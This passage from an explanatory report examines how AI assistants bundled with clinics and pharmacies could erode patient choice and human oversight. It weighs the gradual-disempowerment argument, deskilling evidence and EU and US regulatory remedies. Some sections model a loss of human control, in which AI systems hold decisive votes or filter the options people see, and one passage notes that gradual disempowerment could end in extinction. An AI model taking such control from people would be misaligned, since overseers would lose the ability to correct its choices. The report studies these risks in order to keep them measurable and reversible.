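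AI could weaken this second kind of influence. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, but training a person takes years, and the system doesn't sleep or go on strike. Companies that insist on close human supervision may lose business to those that don't. Some effects could come early, because people have less reason to learn a skill if they expect AI to replace it. If wages then shrink as a share of the economy, so does the money most people can spend, unless governments redistribute income.

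Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states funded mainly by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxing their citizens and often listen to them less. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. AI would also act on any harmful incentives that institutions already have, probably more effectively than people do.

One institution could restrain another, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of on employers, and the state no longer needs their taxes.

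In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the extreme one, they can't secure food, energy or land, and the paper argues that this could end in extinction. Either outcome could happen without a hostile AI or a secret plan, because society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does exactly what its maker specified.

### The same process inside a bundle

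Kulveit and colleagues write about economies, cultures and states. They mention AI that chooses suppliers for companies and recommends products to consumers, but applying their whole argument to a healthcare bundle requires some inference.

A receptionist who hears six patients complain about the same doctor can tell the manager, or quietly book the next patient with someone else. If an AI agent takes the calls, the clinic saves money but loses an employee who might have noticed the problem or objected. The clinic still needs clinicians to prescribe, so the people with the most power to refuse remain involved.

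Businesses could also learn less from customers' choices. Suppose a pharmacy can afford either a pharmacist who spends longer with each patient or a faster delivery service. If patients choose their own pharmacy, those who value the advice will come back for it. If an assistant chooses by price and delivery time, the advice won't attract anyone, and a sensible owner will cut it even though no patient decided it was worthless.

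A series of reasonable decisions can remove the alternative to AI assistants. Suppose a clinic spends $50,000 a year on a phone line that takes 20,000 calls, or $2.50 a call. After most patients switch to assistants, the line takes only 2,000 calls a year, at $25 each, and the clinic closes it. The assistants work as intended and the clinic saves money. But if every clinic in the region does the same, patients who distrust assistants have no clinic to call, and the region has no backup if the assistants fail.

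Assistants could also strengthen feedback. An assistant that asks every patient a week later whether their throat is better would get answers from far more people than a clinic that waits for complaints. But patients would gain influence only if somebody read the answers and had a reason to act on them.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat the public as too passive. Drawing on the sociology of technology, he suggests a much rougher path in which people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers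 did.

People's beliefs can matter as much as the facts. A healthy bank can fail if enough customers think it will, and the public may turn against AI over job cuts that had other causes. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when expectations of powerful AI disrupt society enough to redirect AI's development, which could happen before the technology arrives. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

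Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts by one institution to restrain another and explain why these might backfire, so Jedlička overstates his case when he says they consider only feedback that makes matters worse. He is right that they say little about organised opposition. But opposition may fail, and he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived and that present protests are too small to stop AI's spread. He also accepts that disempowerment might continue gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

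His psychological argument is weaker when applied to bundles because it relies on reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. Patients would probably feel it if an app forbade them to see their own doctor, but they are unlikely to feel it when an assistant leaves a good clinic off a shortlist, because they don't know they have lost anything. Some people may also become attached to their assistants and defend them.

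### Competition, law and the wish for control

Competition is a good answer to the claim about company power if users can easily leave. But Kulveit and colleagues see competition as one of the main reasons for handing work to AI, so it does little to answer their concern. For example, ten rival bundles might each stop offering phone support from humans for fear of being more expensive than the other nine.

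Law is a better answer, as long as governments can still use it. The European Commission's orders to Google and Meta in 2026 show that a regulator can challenge some of the world's largest companies, although Google has appealed. In 2000, South Korea banned doctors from dispensing drugs, which took a profitable business away from a powerful profession. These cases are evidence against the claim that society has already lost the ability to correct its course.

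Existing law, however, seems to protect individual users poorly. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes a legal analysis in which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the law firm AWO worked through four realistic scenarios. They struggled to find any effective legal route to redress for people harmed by an advanced assistant. Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes the Institute's conclusion that the law of England and Wales gives "insufficient protection" against such harms. Parliament could still fill that gap, so the gap would support the claim about society only if lawmakers tried to fill it and couldn't.

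People may also insist on keeping control. *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, a British government research project, drew on interviews with carers, advisers, teachers and charity workers who act on other people's behalf. Their arrangements tended to keep the work visible and easy to interrupt, and to let people share responsibility or take it back. The interviews show what good delegation between people involves, but not whether users will demand the same from a free app.

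It is also unclear how much people have delegated so far. *The social consequences of AI delegation* notes that a growing number of people consult AI about health, law and money before, alongside or instead of an expert, but that evidence of delegation is uneven. Someone who asks three assistants about a sore throat and then calls a doctor, for example, hasn't delegated the decision.

### Can people take the work back?

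Delegation is easy to reverse only if somebody can still do the work. The most relevant evidence comes from bowel examinations. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

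A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter for patients, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. The doctors were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations in total, and tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

People who learn a skill with AI may never acquire it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly varied access to GPT-4 among nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm, so the effect on learning depends heavily on the assistant's design.

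People can become less attentive even when they keep their skills. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Recruiters with a better AI were less accurate than those with a worse one, because they spent less time on each application and followed the AI's advice more often. This is a problem for any bundle that relies on a clinician or patient to catch rare mistakes, because they may check less carefully as the assistant improves.

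All three studies used AI much weaker than the systems of late 2026, and none measured whether patients forget how to find a doctor. Most people could probably still call a clinic after ten years of using an assistant. The phone line, the staff who answered it and the clinicians who had practised without AI would be harder to replace. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing control. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division, because calculators are cheap, reliable and available from many makers.

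### Which steps hold

| Step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument | What is known about service bundles | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people fairly well, but not automatically | Korean doctors gave fewer needless antibiotics once they could no longer profit from selling them | Holds |
| Part of the reason is that institutions need people | Bundles still need clinicians to prescribe and patients to return | Holds, but nobody knows how large a part |
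| AI reduces this need, so people lose influence | Assistants are taking over booking and shortlisting | The first half has begun, the second is uncertain |
| AI follows harmful incentives more effectively | A simulated platform that learned to sell its top places left shoppers much worse off | Plausible, with little evidence from real markets |
| Problems in one institution spread to others | Rich companies can lobby governments, but regulators can also restrain companies | Holds, though corrections spread too |
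| The loss becomes permanent | No known case | Speculative |

The argument depends on whether people lose influence when they are no longer needed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a government's reduced need for taxes. Most retired people don't work, yet they have a great deal of political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whose taxes and labour the state still needs, and that no country has tried running without both. That is a fair reply, but it also means there is no historical evidence of how such a country would behave.

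### How to measure a loss of control

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) call a group that can settle a decision a decisive coalition. Such a coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

For example, suppose five people on a hospital committee decide by majority which pharmacies to recommend. Any three of them can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems replace two members, people still hold most of the seats, but only one of the ten coalitions is all human. Unless all three people agree, a majority needs at least one AI's vote. If AI systems replace a third member, no all-human coalition remains, and the three AI systems can decide alone.

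People can keep all their seats on a decision-making body and still lose influence if AI decides which options reach them. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. For example, a committee of five people might vote freely on three pharmacies without ever hearing of a fourth that the software left out. The end state in their model is one minimal coalition that decides everything. That coalition could be a few executives rather than AI systems, so its membership matters as much as its size.

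Kulveit and colleagues suggest national measures, including AI's share of the economy, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major company decisions they make. Assessing a service bundle requires more local measures.

| What may be slipping | What to measure | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Users' control over their errands | The share of bookings a person confirms, and how often they look at another option first | Nearly everyone confirms and almost nobody looks |
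| Working human alternatives | Test calls to clinics and pharmacies from people without an assistant | Callers can't get an appointment, or wait days longer |
| The company's understanding | Staff predictions of how an update will change recommendations | Staff are often wrong and can't explain why |
| Regulators' power to correct | Time from an order to a measured change in what users receive | The company complies on paper but results stay the same |
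| The ability to recover | Time needed to restore service with the assistant switched off | Service doesn't return until the assistant does |

A confirmation rate means little by itself. If patients approve all 100 bookings an AI assistant proposes but open the list of other clinics only four times, the assistant has made most of the choices.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and regular tests of whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. A clinic could run such a test by switching off its assistant for two days. Suppose the clinic normally takes 200 bookings a day and its staff can handle 80 by phone. After two days, 240 patients are waiting. If the assistant then returns and can take 40 more bookings a day than usual, the clinic needs six days to catch up. If the assistant never returns, the queue grows by 120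 patients a day until the clinic hires and trains more people.

The time it takes to hire temporary receptionists is probably the most useful number, because until they were hired the clinic would have to accept whatever terms the assistant's owner set. A test at one clinic may still make recovery look too easy, because in a national failure every clinic would be trying to hire the same people.

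## Which rules and designs keep a bundle open to challenge

No single rule keeps every part of a bundle open. An antitrust case can undo a harmful tie but usually takes years. Data portability helps users leave, but it doesn't stop an assistant from steering them. The EU has the broadest standing rules for large platforms, but it has not yet designated any AI assistant under its Digital Markets Act (DMA). American patients have strong rights to their medical records, but much weaker rights to have an assistant book a visit or order medicine for them.

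| Remedy | Tying | Steering | Denied access | Switching costs | Lost checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case antitrust | Yes, once proved | Yes, but slowly | Sometimes | Little effect | No |
| Interoperability duties | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Data portability | No | No | Partly | Yes | Helps with second opinions |
| Choice screens | Partly | Only in the choice of assistant | Partly | Little effect | No |
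| Neutrality and disclosure | No | Yes | No | No | Partly, if outsiders can audit |
| Duty of loyalty | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Separation of ownership | Yes, unless contracts replace it | Removes one motive | Removes one motive | No | Partly |

### Antitrust, one case at a time

In July 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case against Meta for building its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. Users could chat with other assistants, but they couldn't remove Meta's from the screen. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank, sets out what the authority has to prove:

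- The messaging service and the assistant are separate products.
- Meta dominates messaging.
- Users have no real choice to take one without the other.
- The conduct is capable of shutting out rivals.

A similar case against Amazon's Health AI would probably fail today. An assistant and a clinic visit are clearly separate products, but Amazon doesn't dominate health assistants, and its users can go to another clinic or pharmacy. Antitrust law rightly leaves a bundle alone while patients have good alternatives.

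The weakness of antitrust cases is that they are slow. The settlement that opened Windows to rival browsers came too late for Netscape, and the Google Shopping case took almost 14 years. Interim orders can be much faster. The European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp about six months after opening its investigation. But an authority that acts this early may later find that the conduct was harmless.

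### How the Digital Markets Act picks gatekeepers

The DMA avoids some of this delay by setting gatekeepers' duties in advance. A firm must first offer a "core platform service", one of ten categories that include search engines, operating systems, web browsers, cloud computing and virtual assistants. The law then presumes it is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests:

- Its yearly turnover in the EU has reached €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its market value is at least €75 billion, and it offers the service in at least three EU countries.
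- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- Its user numbers have met those thresholds in each of the last three years.

The Commission can also designate a firm as a gatekeeper after a market investigation, even if the firm does not meet the numerical thresholds. It opened two such investigations in November 2025, into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the Commission had drafted a decision to designate both. Gatekeepers have six months to comply after designation.

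An annual report published by the Council of the European Union lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as the seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025. It does not list OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity. When Google adds Gemini to Android, the duties that already cover Android can apply, but an independent firm with the same number of users has no such duties unless its assistant fits one of the ten categories.

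The obvious category seems to be "virtual assistant", which the law defines as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls devices. An assistant that books a clinic appointment seems to qualify, but one that only explains symptoms may not.

Counting business users is harder. The DMA's annex counts developers who make their apps available through an assistant. Suppose an assistant has 60 million European users and 8,000 developers have connected their apps to it. It also books appointments at 50,000 clinics through their ordinary websites. The clinics depend on the assistant but have not connected anything to it, so the assistant may fall short of the threshold of 10,000 business users.

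### ChatGPT's designation under a different law

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals mainly with illegal content and risks to society. A month earlier, PinMeTo's *EU weighs ChatGPT as a Digital Markets Act gatekeeper* had described the Commission's assessment as a DMA matter, apparently confusing the two laws.

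The DSA can still restore some outside checks. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will have to assess risks, pay for independent audits, publish a record of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. These duties start in January 2027. They could help researchers discover which sources ChatGPT leaves out, including sources on health, but they don't require OpenAI to treat rival suppliers equally.

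The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, and it is unclear how far it applies to chats that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could now plausibly be designated as a search engine under the DMA as well. However, its search feature reached free users only in December 2024, so it probably can't meet the three-year test yet. To designate it, the Commission would have to wait or open a market investigation.

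The Commission finished its first review of the DMA in April 2026 and proposed no changes to the law or its thresholds. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, notes that many of those consulted wanted the law to cover AI and cloud computing more fully. The next review is due in 2029. Until then, the Commission can designate an assistant under the existing virtual assistant category.

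### What Bostoen and Krämer propose

Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer think the law needs only modest changes. They wrote *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* in 2025 for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Meta, Qualcomm and the French, Greek and British communications regulators supported the project or gave input, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

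Bostoen and Krämer separate two dangers. The more immediate one is that phone makers and other established firms hold back outside agents. The DMA already covers this fairly well, because the main mobile operating systems belong to gatekeepers. The more distant danger is that an agent becomes a gatekeeper itself and steers its users. The DMA's protection against this depends on whether the Commission designates the agent as a gatekeeper.

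They recommend these changes:

| Proposal | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the annex's definition of business users | Clinics and shops that an agent uses without their involvement would count towards the threshold |
| Extend search engines' data-sharing duty to virtual assistants | New assistants could learn from the queries and choices of a dominant assistant's users |
| Add virtual assistants to the ban on forcing businesses to use certain gatekeeper services | An app maker would not have to build in the gatekeeper's assistant |
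| Update the definition of a virtual assistant over time | It would cover agents that act on a need they infer, without a request |

They also suggest, less firmly, requiring cloud providers to offer access on fair terms. The change to the annex seems the most urgent, since the other duties on virtual assistants don't apply until an assistant is designated. The Commission could make this change without reopening the whole law.

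The data-sharing proposal is riskier in healthcare. A search for "sore throat" reveals little about a person, but a month of conversations with an assistant could identify a patient even without a name. Google already has a similar duty. Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) reports that the Commission's July decisions also required it to share anonymised search data with rivals.

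### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) thinks the market is changing too quickly for such rules. Google has listed ICLE among the organisations its American policy team supports, so one of the companies with the most at stake helps fund it.

ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* cites the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic and, like the French authority, the weak network effects in AI. The paper also argues that the DMA's drafters had in mind firms that run a platform and compete with the businesses on it. An independent assistant could become an important gateway without owning anything it might favour.

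A strict ban on building an assistant into other services would also remove the benefits of integration to prevent a harm that may never occur. ICLE prefers competition law, whose general standards can adapt to new products.

Early rules could protect the largest firms. Suppose every company that provides an assistant had to pay $5 million a year for audits. The new firm in the earlier example, with revenue of $2.6 million a month, would spend 16% of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $50 billion a year would spend 0.01%. This is a good reason to exempt small firms, as the DMA's thresholds do, but a weaker argument against duties that apply only to the largest.

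ICLE's evidence that new firms can enter successfully is also stronger for AI models than for the services around them. OpenAI's success shows that a new firm can build a popular assistant, but Amazon can still keep that assistant out of its store. ICLE accepts that waiting too long could let new gatekeepers establish themselves. A reasonable compromise would be to protect access and portability now and add duties on ranking once an assistant has a large and lasting share of users.

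### Interoperability and portability

A company that makes its service work with its rivals' services has to run security checks, support outside developers and sometimes change its product more slowly. Britain has imposed an interoperability duty in banking since 2018. Its largest banks must let authorised outside firms read a customer's account and start payments if the customer agrees.

Millions of people now use the system, known as open banking. It resembles the certified delegation that Zhang and Xu propose, because outside firms need a licence and the bank can't choose which licensed firms to admit. A similar rule for clinics could let any certified assistant book an appointment, but small practices may need help paying to connect their calendars.

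Portability requires less of suppliers. The DMA requires gatekeepers to let users transfer their data continuously and free of charge. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), around 40 outside firms have connected to the gatekeepers' tools. One of them, Fabric, turns a person's data into background information that AI agents can use. Apple and Google are also building a way to transfer data, including messages, photos and passwords, directly between iPhones and Android phones.

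The Commission reports only "thousands" of people using the tools for moving their data, out of about 450 million in the EU. But at some gatekeepers more than 45% of users, and in some cases 90%, refused to let the company combine their personal data. Those users only had to answer a question on the screen, whereas people who want to move their data have to find the tool and know where to send the data. An assistant could offer the transfer when someone joins a rival, which would probably help more than another download page.

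Critics disagree about why the DMA hasn't achieved more. In *Study Finds EU Digital Markets Act Has Failed to Deliver Promised Benefits*, Jones (2026) presents research funded by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include several gatekeepers. BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, instead blames the gatekeepers in *Cosmetic compliance* (2026), saying they probably still break the law far too often. If BEUC is right, the disappointing results so far are a reason to strengthen enforcement.

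### Choice screens

A choice screen asks people to pick a service when they set up a device, so that the maker's own product isn't automatically the default. It is cheap, takes users a few seconds and directly counters the advantage of being installed first.

The results so far are modest. After Apple introduced a browser choice screen in Europe, the browser maker Aloha reported a 250% rise in new users, and Opera reported a 164% rise in new users on iPhone. Both figures come from the companies themselves. With a 164% rise, a browser that had been gaining 1,000 users a week would gain 2,640, which matters to a small firm but might hardly affect Apple's share.

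An American field experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues suggests why choice screens have limited effects. They estimated that making people actively choose a search engine would raise the share of Microsoft's Bing by only about one percentage point. But when they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third preferred to keep it. Choice screens may not raise a rival's share much unless people have already tried it.

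The DMA requires a choice screen for virtual assistants only if the Commission has designated an assistant. If it designated Gemini, for example, Google would have to offer Android users a choice of assistants, which could help OpenAI. The screen would help users choose an assistant, but not a clinic when the assistant later proposes one.

### Neutral rankings and loyal assistants

Airline booking had a similar steering problem in the early 1980s. American Airlines and United owned the computer systems that most US travel agents used to book flights. They listed their own flights first, and agents made most bookings from the first screen. US regulators banned biased displays in 1984 and tightened the rules in 1992, partly because the owners could still give their own flights better service in other ways. The rules expired in 2004, after the airlines had sold the systems.

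This history supports a neutrality rule that covers connection quality as well as ranking order. The DMA's ban on self-preferencing in rankings applies even when the user sees only one result, so an assistant designated under the Act couldn't avoid the ban by recommending only one clinic. Enforcement would still depend on records of the clinics the assistant considered but left out.

Disclosure is easier. An assistant could tell a patient that its company owns the clinic it recommends, or that it searched only clinics that pay a fee. But the patient would still have to find the clinics it left out, and someone with a fever may not bother.

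A duty of loyalty would go further than a ranking rule by requiring an assistant to put its user's interests first, much as a lawyer must for a client. It would cover conduct that a ranking rule might miss, such as suggesting a needless visit. But it is hard to prove what a loyal assistant would have done, because two clinics may be equally good choices, and patients may differ on whether they prefer a short drive or a low price.

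A loyalty rule would also affect how assistants earn money. In the earlier example, clinic A was worth $5 more to the patient, but clinic B paid the assistant a $20 commission. If the rule banned commissions and the operator charged patients $20 a booking instead, patients would get the better clinic but end up $15 worse off, unless clinics cut their prices. A milder rule could let the operator collect the same fee from every clinic. The operator would then have no financial reason to prefer B, though it would still have a reason to prefer a clinic it owned.

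Britain banned commissions on most new investment advice at the end of 2012. The ban removed an obvious reason for advisers to recommend expensive products, but many people with small savings were unwilling or unable to pay for advice directly. Lawmakers could create the same problem for users of free assistants if they banned every payment from suppliers at once.

### Splitting up healthcare companies

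Separating ownership removes a company's reason to favour its own clinic or pharmacy. In February 2026, US senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Break Up Big Medicine Act. It would ban a company from owning both a medical provider and either an insurer or a pharmacy benefit manager (a company that manages drug benefits). It would also separate drug and medical device wholesalers from medical providers. Companies would have a year to sell the businesses they couldn't keep.

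The bill, which Congress has not passed, would force UnitedHealth to separate its insurer from Optum's medical practices. But it seems not to affect Amazon's bundle, because Amazon owns neither an insurer nor a pharmacy benefit manager. A law aimed at AI bundles would have to ban joint ownership of an assistant and a clinic, or of a clinic and a pharmacy.

Warren and Hawley had earlier proposed separating pharmacies from insurers and pharmacy benefit managers. Arkansas passed a similar law in 2025, banning pharmacy benefit managers from owning pharmacies there. CVS, which owns both, said it would have to close 23 pharmacies. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. Such closures would hurt a small town, though a forced sale could keep some of the pharmacies open.

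Separation can also raise prices. In the earlier example of two monopolies, a single owner charged $50 for a visit and medicine, while separate owners charged about $67 in total. A split would cost patients a third more, unless one of the two markets became competitive. Broadly written bans could break up integrated systems that work well, such as Kaiser Permanente.

The 1984 break-up of the American telephone company AT&T is a more encouraging precedent. It separated local telephone networks from AT&T's long-distance business, whose share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to under 60% within a decade. But the local networks also had to give rival long-distance companies connections equal to AT&T's. Without a similar duty, a clinic that Amazon sold could agree to work only with Amazon's assistant.

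### Rights to medical records

American patients have had a legal right to copies of their medical records for decades. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made it much easier for AI assistants to retrieve those records. It bans "information blocking", or unreasonable interference with access to electronic health information. Certified record software must also let an app of the patient's choice fetch data through a standard connection.

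An assistant that a patient has authorised can collect test results and medication records from many clinics without negotiating with each one. Software developers that block access can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and clinics that block it can lose some Medicare payments. The rules allow exceptions to protect privacy and security and to prevent harm. In December 2025 the health department proposed stating explicitly that access includes automated access by AI systems.

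These rules have two gaps for anyone who wants to change assistants. First, they mostly let an assistant read the record, but don't generally require a clinic to accept its bookings or refill requests. Second, they apply to clinics, record software and data exchanges, but usually not to general chatbots. A clinic may have to send a patient's records to ChatGPT, but the same law doesn't require OpenAI to send months of symptom conversations to a rival.

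Greater access also puts privacy at risk. HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, generally stops protecting a copy of the record once it reaches an app that isn't run on behalf of a clinic or insurer. Consumer laws still apply, but they are less specific. A right to move records would be safer if the assistants that received them had to meet similar privacy standards.

### Changing one link and keeping the rest

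For the American adult with the sore throat, the useful test is whether they can replace one supplier without rebuilding the whole chain.

| What the patient wants | What already helps | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the assistant, change the pharmacy | The clinician can send the prescription to a pharmacy the patient names | A duty to show other pharmacies fairly, and a connection for price, stock and delivery |
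| Keep the clinic, change the assistant | Record-access rules, and Zocdoc for many clinics | A right for any safe assistant to book and send messages, and a way to move the old assistant's memory |
| Keep the clinic and pharmacy, use no assistant | Phone lines and reception desks | A guarantee that these will stay open |

Changing the pharmacy is the easiest of these. Amazon's assistant already allows it, and the patient needs only the new pharmacy's name and address. Finding out that a cheaper pharmacy exists is harder. A neutrality rule helps most with that. Separate ownership of the pharmacy would help only if the assistant's owner didn't then start taking commissions from it.

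Switching to a new assistant requires both portability and an interoperability duty. Portability gives the new assistant the medical record and the patient's preferences, and the interoperability duty gives it permission to act at the clinic. Amazon wouldn't have to separate from One Medical, as long as the clinic accepted bookings from other certified assistants on equal terms.

Patients who want no assistant need a different kind of rule. A regulator could require large clinic groups to answer calls within a set time, even when few patients phone. In the earlier example, each call cost the clinic $25 when few patients phoned, so the rule would be expensive for a small practice. Several practices could share the cost of one phone service, which would also let their patients book if the assistants failed.
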